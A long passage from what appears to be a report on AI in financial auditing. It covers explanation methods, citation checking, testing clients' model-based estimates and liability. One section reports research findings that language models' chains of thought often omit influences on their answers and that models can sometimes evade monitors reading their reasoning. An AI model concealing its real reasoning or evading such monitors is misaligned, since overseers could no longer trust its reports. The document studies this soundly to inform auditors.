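Explanations of flagged entries also can't reveal what a detector never flags. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in the ledgers of four real companies. On the largest ledger, three detectors each placed an average of 98 planted anomalies among their first 100 postings. At least 95.8 of those were postings to a previously unused account. An auditor could read 98 accurate explanations that all listed "new account" as the reason and have no reason to suspect that the list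 contained almost none of the other four types.

### The case for models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it is a mistake to build an opaque model and then explain it. She favors interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points system with a few items.

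She argues that a separate explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation that closely agrees with a model may still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, an explanation might link an anomaly score to a particular clerk who works nights, when the model actually uses the posting hour. The explanation would predict the scores well but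 direct suspicion at the clerk instead of the posting hour.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, interpretable models need not be less accurate. She says there is often no significant difference in accuracy on tables whose columns people understand. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

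A ledger is this kind of data, and the first detector in this section could be a points system. Each entry would start with one point and get one more for a large amount, two more for a late hour, and another five if both apply. Dividing the total by ten gives the same four scores as before, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90, and the five extra points make the importance of the combination clear.

Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would make opaque models rare in these decisions. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An audit firm could make this comparison and report it during certification at little cost.

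### Replies to Rudin

Lundberg and Lee say that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, but the evidence for journal entries is closer to Rudin's view. In tests by Gronewald and colleagues, a fairly simple detector, which scores each posting by its distance from the most similar ones, found the most planted anomalies in the first 100 postings on three of the four company ledgers. On the fourth, a standard linear technique tied with two neural networks. These simple methods aren't fully interpretable in Rudin's sense, but an auditor can at least look at the similar postings. Because the anomalies were artificial, the methods might rank differently on real fraud.

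Rudin's argument is much weaker for text, because nobody has an interpretable model that can read 2,000 differently worded contracts as well as a large language model. A firm could use a language model to extract the terms and a points system to score them, as in the FRC's contract example. The extraction would still be opaque, though the scoring would be easy to follow.

Interpretable models can also take more expert time to build. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than that extra time. Large audit firms can spread the expense over thousands of audits, which gives them another reason to accept it.

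Another objection is that people can evade a model they understand. Rudin says that a well-designed system should still work when it is public, since people who raise their score under a good credit model should become more creditworthy. That reasoning doesn't apply to fraud tests, which a dishonest manager may try to evade. But a firm can keep a points system secret from clients and still let its own auditors and inspectors read it, so the risk of evasion is no reason to make the model opaque.

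How accurate an explanation needs to be may depend on how an auditor uses it. A wrong explanation wastes some time if the auditor uses it only to decide where to look, but it could leave a fraud undiscovered if the auditor uses it to dismiss a flagged entry. Rudin's 10% failure rate may be tolerable in the first case and far too high in the second.

### When a language model gives its reasons

Language models can explain their output in ordinary sentences. *AuditCopilot* (2025) tested them on journal entries and reports that they detected anomalies about as well as classic machine learning while providing "rich, interpretable explanations". But an explanation that is easy to read may not describe what actually led the model to flag the entry.

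The FRC suggests that a tool might show its chain of thought, including references to the information it considered, to help auditors interpret its output correctly. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, so it may not be an accurate record of the model's reasoning, even though it looks like one.

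In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how completely a model's chain of thought records what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

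Auditors create similar conditions whenever they upload last year's working papers. Suppose last year's memo calls a provision adequate, and the model reaches the same conclusion about this year's. Its chain of thought might discuss claims and legal costs without mentioning the memo. A reviewer would think the model had assessed this year's evidence, when it had mostly copied last year's answer.

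Another group at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but it didn't accurately explain how. When the researchers asked, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

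Chains of thought can still be informative despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a harder problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the hints were so complicated that the models had to reason about them to use them, the chains of thought almost always showed that the models had used them. An auditor may therefore have more reason to trust the written steps of a long lease calculation than the reasons a model gives for a quick judgement.

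The reliability of this text can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI measures "monitorability", which is roughly how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally helped. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning. Monitorability doesn't measure whether a model gives an auditor complete reasons, but a firm has little reason to assume that a new model's explanations will be as good as those of the model it certified. Some vendors also show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out more.

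A firm can test the influence of last year's memo without relying on the model's explanation by running the task 20 times with the memo and 20 times without it. If the model calls the provision adequate in 18 runs with the memo and only six without it, the memo clearly affects the model's answer, regardless of what appears in the chain of thought. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for simpler models. The test can't establish whether the provision is adequate, but it shows that the model's agreement with last year's conclusion isn't independent evidence.

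### Explanations and wrong answers

An explanation should help people accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, but in experiments, explanations have often made people more likely to accept both. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the answer and the system's confidence in it.

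Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in a newer experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

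Explanations can reduce a reviewer's total mistakes while increasing the number of errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and so wrongly rejects 90 answers and misses 40 errors. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and so wrongly rejects 45 answers and misses 60 errors. Total mistakes fall from 130 to 105, but missed errors rise from 40 to 60. If a missed error does much more harm than a wrongly rejected answer, the firm would be better off without the explanations.

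Interpretable models can have this effect too, which complicates Rudin's argument. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. Krishna and colleagues cite this work as a warning about supposedly interpretable models.

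None of these participants was auditing a company, and auditors may read explanations more critically. Research on audit tools often measures other outcomes, such as users' confidence. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) describes a tool for internal auditors that adds SHAP explanations to its anomaly scores. Experts who evaluated it reported more confidence in their decisions and better documentation. More confidence helps only if the decisions are right, and the paper leaves tests on real banking data to future work.

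Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI system's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations rarely help people decide unless they also help people verify the answer.

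### Checking the source instead

An explanation is about why a model gave an answer, but auditors usually care more about verifying whether the answer is correct. If a tool reports that a lease ends in March 2031 and cites clause 14.2, the auditor can read that clause in the lease, and it then matters little how the model found the date.

Both of the FRC's 2026 examples allow such checks by making the model cite labelled passages. The FRC also expects a model to make things up less often when it has to provide a source.

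A citation helps only if someone reads the source, because a wrong citation otherwise looks just like a right one. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang examined four search products that answered questions in sentences with citations. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they accompanied. Today's tools may be much better, and an audit tool that searches a few labelled documents has an easier task than one that searches the web.

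A cited passage can also be accurate and still mislead. Clause 14.2 of the lease may give an end date of March 2031, while an amendment signed two years later extends the lease to 2036. An auditor who checked the citation against the clause would find that they matched. A tool can reduce this risk by searching for amendments to each clause it cites, and an auditor who knows the client may remember that the company renegotiated the lease.

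Checking citations can't reveal what the model left out, as with the missing environmental rule in the shipping company's audit. For example, a tool might list 60 refund clauses from 50 contracts, each correctly cited, when the contracts contain 75.

Auditors already know this problem from testing ledgers. They check whether recorded sales are genuine by tracing ledger entries back to delivery notes, and they look for missing sales by tracing delivery notes to the ledger. Checking citations is like the first test, since it starts from what the tool reported. To look for omissions, the auditor has to start with the contracts.

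This takes longer, since reading all 50 contracts at half an hour each takes 25 hours. Reading ten chosen at random would take five hours, but a small random sample is better at exposing a widespread fault than at finding a single important omission.

Some outputs are judgements that no source can confirm. A model can correctly cite the sales forecast, the order book and last year's results, but none of them establishes that 8% growth is reasonable. The auditor can verify the cited facts but still has to judge whether the growth rate is reasonable.

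## How does an auditor check figures that a client's model produced?

An audit firm can refuse to use a tool it doesn't trust, but it can't choose its clients' tools. A bank may predict loan defaults with machine learning, an investment fund may value unlisted shares with a vendor's model, and a retailer may use an AI system to assign each purchase to an account. The auditor needs enough evidence about the resulting figures, even if nobody at the client understands how the model produced them.

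Companies still use AI mainly for accounting research and document review, though some have begun using it to close their books and run internal controls, according to US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accounting staff cited in Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish news report. O'Bannon's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (2026) reports that AI is also being used for the estimates and judgements that auditors review. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, the finance chief of Garner Health, which has almost 750 employees but only four accountants, says Claude generates everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close.

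The SEC's staff say that management remains responsible for the accounts and can't pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. A finance director who can't support a figure therefore can't satisfy the auditor by blaming the vendor's secrecy.

### Finding out where the client uses AI

The half of the AICPA's October 2026 practice aid that covers companies' use of AI starts with how far the company relies on it. According to Bacudo, auditors should determine this early in the audit, covering both direct use in the company's accounting and indirect use through other parts of the business. Indirect uses are easy to miss. If a sales department's model scores customers' creditworthiness and the accountants use those scores to estimate bad debts, the finance director might honestly say that the accounts department doesn't use AI.

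The AICPA also distinguishes AI from standard automation, because the difference may affect the risk assessment. A fixed rule that codes every invoice from an electricity company as an energy cost treats identical invoices the same way, so auditors can test it on a few items and rely on it until somebody changes the program. A language model may code two identical invoices differently, so a few correct results provide much less assurance.

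Auditors should also consider the quality of the data, including its accuracy, completeness, relevance and diversity. For example, a model trained mostly on loans to salaried borrowers may be inaccurate for self-employed ones. The audit team may need a specialist to assess the data.

The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on assessing the risk of misstatement and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI. These are the hardest parts of the job, and for now auditors have to work out how to do them from the general standards.

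### Three ways to test an estimate

For companies' estimates, the main international standard is ISA 540 (Revised). The 2018 text, which the Philippines' standard-setter adopted as AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, gives auditors three routes. They must use at least one:

- obtain evidence from events up to the date of the audit report
- test how management made the estimate
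- develop their own estimate or range

Auditors can combine the routes or use a different one for each assumption. They mustn't design their tests to favour evidence that supports management's figure.

A bank's allowance for loan losses shows how the routes work. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected loss = amount lent × probability of default × share lost on default

Suppose a bank has lent £1 billion in 10,000 loans of £100,000 each. Its machine-learning model predicts that 2% of the loans will default over the next year, and the bank expects to lose 40% of the amount lent on each loan that defaults. Its allowance for loan losses is £1 billion × 2% × 40%, or £8 million. If the right default rate is 2.5%, the allowance should be £10 million. The £2 million difference exceeds the auditor's materiality threshold of £1.5 million.

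The auditor needs fairly precise evidence, because an error of 0.375 percentage points in the default rate would reach the threshold. Smaller errors can also reach it in combination. Raising either the default rate to 2.2% or the loss on default to 44% adds £0.8 million to the allowance, and raising both adds £1.68 million.

### Using later events

A model's opacity matters least when the auditor can compare its prediction with what happened. If a company sells its entire stock of a discontinued product in January, the price is good evidence of what the stock was worth in December, however the company estimated that value.

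Loan losses take longer to appear. If the bank's auditor signs two months after the year end and defaults occur evenly through the year, about 33 loans will have defaulted by then at the 2% rate and about 42 at the 2.5% rate. These numbers are so close that a cut-off halfway between them would point to the wrong rate about a quarter of the time, even if the defaults were independent.

The early defaults may also provide little evidence about borrowers who were still paying at the year end. Banks commonly treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so a loan that defaults by the end of February was already late at the year end.

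The fair value of an unlisted share is its value at the year end, so a sale the following March can be a poor check on the model's valuation if the market has changed in between.

### Testing how management made the estimate

Opacity causes the most trouble when the auditor tests management's own process. Under ISA 540, this means examining the method, the significant assumptions, the data and how management chose the final figure. In a traditional model, the auditor can find the unemployment assumption and ask why the bank chose it. In an opaque model, an important assumption, such as that borrowers with growing overdrafts will behave as they did five years ago, may exist only as a pattern learnt from old data. Attribution methods can indicate which inputs influenced a prediction, but not whether the pattern still holds.

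The auditor can still run the model with different inputs. If raising the unemployment forecast from 5% to 8% hardly changes the predicted defaults, the bank needs to explain why. The auditor should also check whether the bank's assumptions are consistent with each other. If the bank budgets for 7% unemployment but gives its loss model a forecast of 5%, the auditor can spot the problem without seeing how the model works.

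ISA 540 also requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out. If the model predicted that 1.8% of loans would default last year and 2.3% did, it may underestimate defaults. But one bad year doesn't prove this, since an unexpected recession could have caused the same gap.

Managers sometimes adjust a model's output before it reaches the accounts. If a bank's model produced £9.7 million and its managers cut that to £8 million, most of any dispute over the figure would be about the managers' judgement, which the auditor can question in the ordinary way. An auditor who concentrates on the opaque model could easily miss the adjustment.

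### Developing an independent estimate

The auditor can avoid some of the difficulty of checking the client's model by making a separate estimate. ISA 540 allows several methods, including using a different model, putting other assumptions into the client's model, or hiring a specialist. The auditor then has to show that the method, assumptions and data are appropriate. Replacing the client's opaque model with an opaque model from the audit firm doesn't remove the problem, because the same requirements apply to both.

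Under ISA 540, the size of any misstatement depends on whether the evidence supports a single figure or a range:

| What the auditor's evidence supports | Misstatement in the bank's £8 million allowance |
|---|---|
| £10 million | £2 million |
| £9 million to £11 million | £1 million, the distance to the nearest end |
| £7 million to £11 million | None |

The widest range spans £4 million, more than twice the materiality threshold. ISA 540 allows this because estimates in banking and insurance can be very uncertain, but the accounts must then describe the uncertainty properly. Since a wide range can also let auditors avoid an argument with the client, they may include only amounts that are reasonable and supported by evidence. Running an opaque model 100 times and taking the lowest and highest answers would show how much its output varies but wouldn't establish which amounts are reasonable.

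If management repeatedly chooses the end of the range that gives the highest profit, the auditor has to consider whether its choices are biased, even though each estimate is within its range.

### Deciding between 2% and 2.5%

The auditor could decide between the two default rates by looking for the loans that account for the difference. Suppose £800 million of the bank's loans are of a type it has made for years, with a steady default rate of 1.75%, and the other £200 million are new loans arranged by brokers. The overall rate is 2% if 3% of the broker loans default, and 2.5% if 5.5% do.

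The auditor can now concentrate on 2,000 loans instead of 10,000. They could compare missed payments on the broker loans with those on the older loans when they were the same age. If 4% of broker borrowers are behind after six months, compared with 1% of the others at that stage, a default rate of 3% looks too low. The auditor could also read a sample of the loan files to see whether the brokers verified borrowers' incomes, and look for other lenders' results on similar loans.

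If the model's training data contain hardly any broker loans, the 2% prediction depends on treating new borrowers like old ones. The auditor would then have good reason to give the payment records more weight than the model, even if the model had been accurate in previous years.

### Transactions that a model coded

AI-coded transactions are usually easier to check than estimates, because an invoice often shows which account a purchase belongs in. The main difficulty is that a model can repeat a mistake many times. For example, it might record every invoice from one maintenance company as a purchase of new equipment. The cost would then go on the balance sheet as an asset instead of reducing this year's profit. Checking later payments would confirm the amounts but wouldn't reveal that they were in the wrong account.

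If these invoices make up 0.5% of all purchases, a random sample of 60 has only a 26% chance of including one. The auditor would be more likely to find one by sorting purchases by supplier, or by asking why repair costs have fallen from £3 million to £1 million while the company's machines have got older.

### Controls over the model

Testing a figure directly doesn't always give an auditor enough evidence. ISA 540 gives the example of complex models for loan losses, where the auditor may also need to test the client's controls over the model. The table shows how an auditor might test five common kinds of control.

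| Control | What the client does | What the auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Prevents the people who configure the model from approving its results | Whether anyone's access rights allow them to do both |
| Data | Reconciles the loans in the model to the lending system | Whether the totals agree, and whether sampled loans match their signed agreements |
| Change approval | Requires approval for new versions, prompts and settings | Whether every change in the system's own log had approval beforehand |
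| Validation | Has people who didn't build the model test it before use | Whether the test loans resemble the current ones, and whether the model passed |
| Monitoring | Compares predicted and actual defaults every quarter | Whether staff investigated large differences and fixed the cause |

An auditor testing changes to an AI system has to start from the system's log, because signed approvals don't include changes that nobody submitted for approval. *AI for ICFR*, an article on internal controls by the accounting firm Crowe, notes that configuration changes can materially affect an AI system's results. A single altered prompt could therefore matter as much as a new model.

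Companies have begun to get advice on designing such controls. COSO, whose internal control framework most listed US companies use, divides uses of generative AI into eight types, such as posting entries and making judgements, and suggests controls for each. The finance executives' association FEI (2026) proposes checking a system's outcomes instead of auditing the inner workings of a "black box", using methods such as human checkpoints, tests against known answers, a second "challenger" model and continuous monitoring.

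Outcome tests are more convincing for a model that codes invoices than for one that predicts loan losses. A company can determine the right account for 1,000 old invoices and expect the answers to remain right next year. A bank knows which of its old loans defaulted, but a model that predicts those defaults perfectly can still mispredict new ones when interest rates rise.

Auditors also need to test human approval. A client may require an accountant to approve every journal entry an AI system prepares, and every entry may have a recorded approval. But if one person approved 3,000 entries in four hours, they spent an average of less than five seconds on each, and the auditor would have little reason to rely on that control.

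Controls make it more likely that the bank used complete data and the approved model, but even excellent controls can't establish that 2% is the right default rate, because the forecast still depends on judgement. The IAASB recognises in ISA 540's application material that controls have inherent limits for highly subjective estimates, and that auditors may therefore focus more on testing the figure itself.

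### What US bank regulators expect

Banks have had formal guidance on managing models for longer than most companies. In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They also plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

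The guidance still covers machine-learning models that are neither generative nor agentic, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The model that predicts the 2% default rate would be covered, but a language model that reads borrowers' letters and rates their financial difficulties would not. If the first model uses those ratings, only part of the process behind the allowance falls under the guidance. Banks must manage the risks of the excluded tools under their general risk management and governance.

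The agencies also dropped the 2011 expectation that banks review or validate models at least once a year, and they expect less detailed validation of vendors' models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bank has recently tested its loss model, or that it tested a generative tool in the same way. The auditor still needs as much evidence as before, because a bank can follow all the guidance and still have an allowance that is £2 million too low.

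### When both sides use the same model

An auditor's estimate is a useful check on a client's figure only if the two are produced independently. Anthropic supplies both KPMG's US firm and Garner Health, so an auditor and a client could rely on the same model. If that model misreads a loan clause, the two figures may agree because both contain the same error.

Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the bank's allowance is materially wrong. A good independent estimate would agree with a correct allowance 90% of the time and with a wrong one 10% of the time. If the estimate agrees with the allowance, the chance that the allowance is wrong falls to about 3%. But if the auditor's model shares weaknesses with the bank's and would therefore agree with a wrong allowance 80% of the time, agreement reduces the chance only to about 18%.

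Different models can also share data. Two lenders' models from different vendors may both use the same credit agency's scores, which may not yet include a popular new kind of borrowing. Under ISA 540, auditors may need less evidence about each source when several independent sources agree, but two products that use the same scores shouldn't count as two independent sources. The bank's own challenger model may also add no independent evidence if its developers trained it on the same loans as the main model.

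The auditor should ask which foundation model and which outside data the client's system uses, though a vendor may refuse to say. It is safer to include evidence that doesn't depend on any model, such as payment records, signed contracts or a simple average of past default rates. A simple average may be less accurate than machine learning, but if it gives 2.6% when the client's and the auditor's models both give 2%, somebody has to explain the difference.

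### When the auditor can't get enough evidence

An opaque model isn't itself a reason to withhold a favourable opinion. If payment records and a reliable independent estimate support the £8 million, the auditor doesn't need to know how the bank's model arrived at it.

If management hasn't dealt properly with the uncertainty in an estimate, ISA 540 requires the auditor to ask management for more work, such as recalculating the allowance under different assumptions. If the response is inadequate, the auditor must develop an independent estimate or range where practicable, and consider whether the client's controls are deficient. Management's written assurance that the model is sound can't replace this evidence.

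The auditor then has to distinguish uncertainty about the future from missing evidence. Suppose the auditor has examined the broker loans thoroughly and the evidence supports any default rate between 2% and 2.5%. The £8 million is then within the reasonable range, and the auditor can give a favourable opinion if the accounts explain the uncertainty. But if the bank has lost the payment records for the broker loans, the auditor may be unable to tell whether 2% is reasonable.

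Under ISA 705, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify the opinion if the possible misstatements could be material but not pervasive. The auditor then states that the accounts give a fair picture except for the possible effects of the matter in doubt. A qualified opinion would fit a doubt of about £2 million confined to the loan-loss allowance. If the possible effects are material and pervasive, the auditor must disclaim the opinion, which means giving none. That could happen if the bank couldn't show which loans existed, because the doubt would then extend to its assets, interest income and perhaps its ability to stay in business.

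If the evidence instead shows that the allowance should be £10 million and the bank refuses to change it, the auditor has enough evidence but disagrees with the accounts. The auditor then issues a qualified opinion or, if the effects are pervasive, an adverse opinion, which means that the accounts don't give a fair picture.

The client may also refuse access to the model or its data. If this could lead to a qualification or disclaimer, the auditor must ask management to grant access and, if it refuses, tell the board. If the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor should resign if that is practicable and legal, or else disclaim an opinion. For companies listed in the United States, the SEC generally doesn't accept accounts with a disclaimer or a qualification over missing evidence, so the company has a strong reason to find the evidence before it files.

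## Who is accountable when an AI-assisted audit fails?

When an audit misses a fraud, several people have usually contributed, and they face very different consequences. Suppose the finance director of a London-listed medical equipment maker overstates the year's revenue by £12 million. He does this by recording sales to distributors who he knows will return the goods for a full refund. Their right to do so appears only in schedules at the back of 30 scanned contracts.

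The auditor's AI agent reads all the company's contracts and matches the sales to genuine delivery notes, but misses the schedules. A junior reviewer approves 300 of the agent's results in one afternoon, including those 30. The engagement partner notices that December sales have doubled and accepts the finance director's explanation that demand was strong.

The agent passed certification, but the vendor updated the underlying model six weeks before the year end. The certification team approved the new version after repeating a test that contained no scanned contracts. The firm gives a favourable opinion. A year later the goods come back, and the company, which borrowed and expanded because of the false profit, loses £20 million.

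### Discipline, damages and contracts

Regulatory discipline punishes a breach of professional rules, whether or not anyone lost money. A negligence claim compensates a loss, so the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the loss. A contract claim depends on what the parties promised each other and how far they limited their liability. The table shows how each of these routes applies under British rules.

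| | Main duty | Discipline or prosecution | Claim for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | To the company, to act honestly; also not to mislead the auditor | Prosecution and a ban on being a director | The company can sue |
| Audit firm | To the company, to use reasonable skill and care; also to follow auditing standards | A fine or loss of registration | The company can sue in contract and negligence |
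| Engagement partner | To follow auditing standards | A fine, a reprimand or exclusion from the profession | The company normally sues the firm instead |
| Junior reviewer | To the employer, to work carefully; also to follow the ethics code | Discipline by a professional body, if a member | The company normally sues the firm instead |
| Certification team | To the employer, to work carefully | The regulator normally pursues the firm | The company normally sues the firm instead |
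| Model vendor | To the audit firm, to do what their contract promises | Audit regulators have no direct power over it | The audit firm can sue, within the contract's limits |

The finance director did the most serious wrong. Under the Companies Act 2006, a person who knowingly or recklessly misleads an auditor can go to prison for up to two years. But he probably can't repay £20 million, so the company will try to recover the money from the audit firm, which has insurance.

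Shareholders have a weaker claim against the auditor than the company does. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords ruled that an auditor doesn't normally owe a duty of care to individual investors who use the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. In the United States, investors can sue an auditor for securities fraud, but they must generally prove that the auditor knew the opinion was false or was reckless. Missing the schedules would hardly meet that standard, though ignoring several warnings that the agent couldn't read scans might.

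Regulators can discipline the firm and the partner together. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed. It also fined the lead partner £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. That case did not involve AI, but the same procedure would apply to the medical equipment audit.

The certification team is harder to hold accountable because its members don't sign opinions. American rules come closest to covering them. In 2024 the PCAOB lowered the threshold for holding individuals liable for their firm's violations from recklessness to negligence, provided that they contributed directly and substantially to the violation (CFO Brew, 2024). A partner in charge of certification could fall under that rule, but it is less clear whether a software engineer who never worked on an audit would.

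### Why the tool can't take the blame

When the FRC published its 2026 guidance, Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said that "it is people – the firms and responsible individuals – who are accountable", according to Board Agenda. Responsible individuals are the people a British firm authorises to sign audit opinions. India's regulator takes the same view. It also warns that indiscriminate reliance on a machine's output may itself be a failure of professional competence and due care, Financial Express reports.

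One practical reason for this position is that regulators can punish the firms and people they license, but not a model, and usually not its vendor. If firms could defend themselves by blaming the tool, the FRC could hold nobody accountable for the 30 missed schedules. Firms would also have an incentive to know as little as possible about their tools.

However, an auditor can be accountable for a wrong opinion without being at fault, since even a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud. The regulators' statements establish who has to explain the failure, but not what would count as a good explanation.

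### Reasonable reliance on a certified tool

A court would ask what a reasonably competent auditor would have done. Jones and Highley think an AI system's mistake is unlikely to provide a defence by itself or lower the standard expected of the auditor. They expect auditors will have to show that they made reasonable checks on the technology before deploying it and while using it.

By that standard, the medical equipment firm has a weak case. Its team read scanned contracts with a model version that nobody had tested on scans. The firm would have a much stronger case if the testing had included 1,000 scanned contracts and the new version had found 99% of the return rights in them.

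The partner's accountability depends less on the tool. If the certification team approved the tool for contracts in general and didn't mention scans, the partner had little reason to suspect a gap. But a doubling of December sales is a classic sign of inflated revenue. With or without AI, the partner should have asked for more than the finance director's word, and better certification wouldn't excuse the failure to do so.

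The FRC's guidance isn't binding, but it may gradually settle some of these arguments. Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the FRC's suggested safeguards as a useful checklist and advises firms to compare their practices with them. If most large firms do so, a claimant could point to the guidance as evidence of what competent firms do. But the guidance leaves so much to professional judgement that expert witnesses on both sides could cite it.

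Worked examples would help more. According to Jones, in *The risks and rewards of AI*, firms want more real cases, and the FRC has announced a sandbox where they can test AI tools with its input. A court wouldn't have to accept a method tested in the sandbox, but an auditor who departed from that method would need a reason.

### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

If the firm had instead used no AI, tested 60 contracts by hand and selected none of the 30, a claimant might argue that the firm should have used a tool that reads every contract.

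*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is an American precedent from shipping. In 1928, two tugs without working radios lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Working radios would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a precaution that reduces the probability without removing it, the condition becomes

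cost < reduction in probability × loss

Suppose the AI tool would have added £30,000 to the cost of the audit and cut the chance of missing a fraud this size from 0.5% to 0.3%. The expected saving is 0.2% × £20 million, or £40,000, so the firm should have used it. If the tool would have cut the chance only to 0.4%, the expected saving is £20,000 and the firm was right not to use it.

Nobody can yet put real figures into this formula, because hardly any firm measures how its tools affect audit quality. English courts are also more lenient towards professionals than Hand was. They usually accept a practice that a responsible body of professionals supports, unless it has no logical basis. An auditor who tests samples manually is therefore fairly safe from liability while many competent firms do the same, but the risk will grow as they stop.

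A firm may run AI alongside a conventional audit, as KPMG's UK firm has done. If the agents flag the return rights and the human team doesn't follow up because the trial isn't part of the audit, the firm will hold a record showing that its own software found the fraud. The claimant would no longer have to speculate about whether AI would have helped.

### Sharing the loss with the vendor

The audit firm may not have to pay the whole £20 million. In *AssetCo v Grant Thornton* (2019), where the auditor had failed to detect dishonesty by senior managers, the judge reduced the company's damages by 25% because the company was partly at fault. The same reduction would leave the medical equipment auditor with £15 million to pay.

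The audit firm could then try to recover its loss from the vendor whose update caused the missed clauses. Jones and Highley expect technology providers to protect themselves with exclusions in their standard terms, and think liability is unlikely to shift to providers, though they noted in July 2026 that this had yet to be tested. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at the previous year's fees of £2 million, the firm still bears at least £13 million. If the vendor never promised that the model would be accurate, the firm may recover nothing. English judges can strike down an unreasonable limit in standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for a large business that had good legal advice.

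The company has no contract with the vendor, and English courts rarely allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product from December 2026, but they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so they wouldn't help a company with a trading loss.

Auditors can't protect themselves in the same way. A British company can agree to limit its auditor's liability only with its shareholders' approval, and the limit has to be fair and reasonable. In the United States, the SEC considers an auditor no longer independent if the client promises to reimburse the auditor for losses caused by the auditor's own negligence. The auditor can therefore hardly limit its liability to the client, while the vendor's liability to the auditor may be very small.

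A large firm can negotiate better terms, such as advance notice of every model update, and that notice might be worth more than a higher cap. If the certification team had known that the update changed how the model reads scans, it could have tested the change before the audit. A small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. India's regulator also warns that a firm can't treat these terms as a substitute for its own responsibility to protect clients' data.

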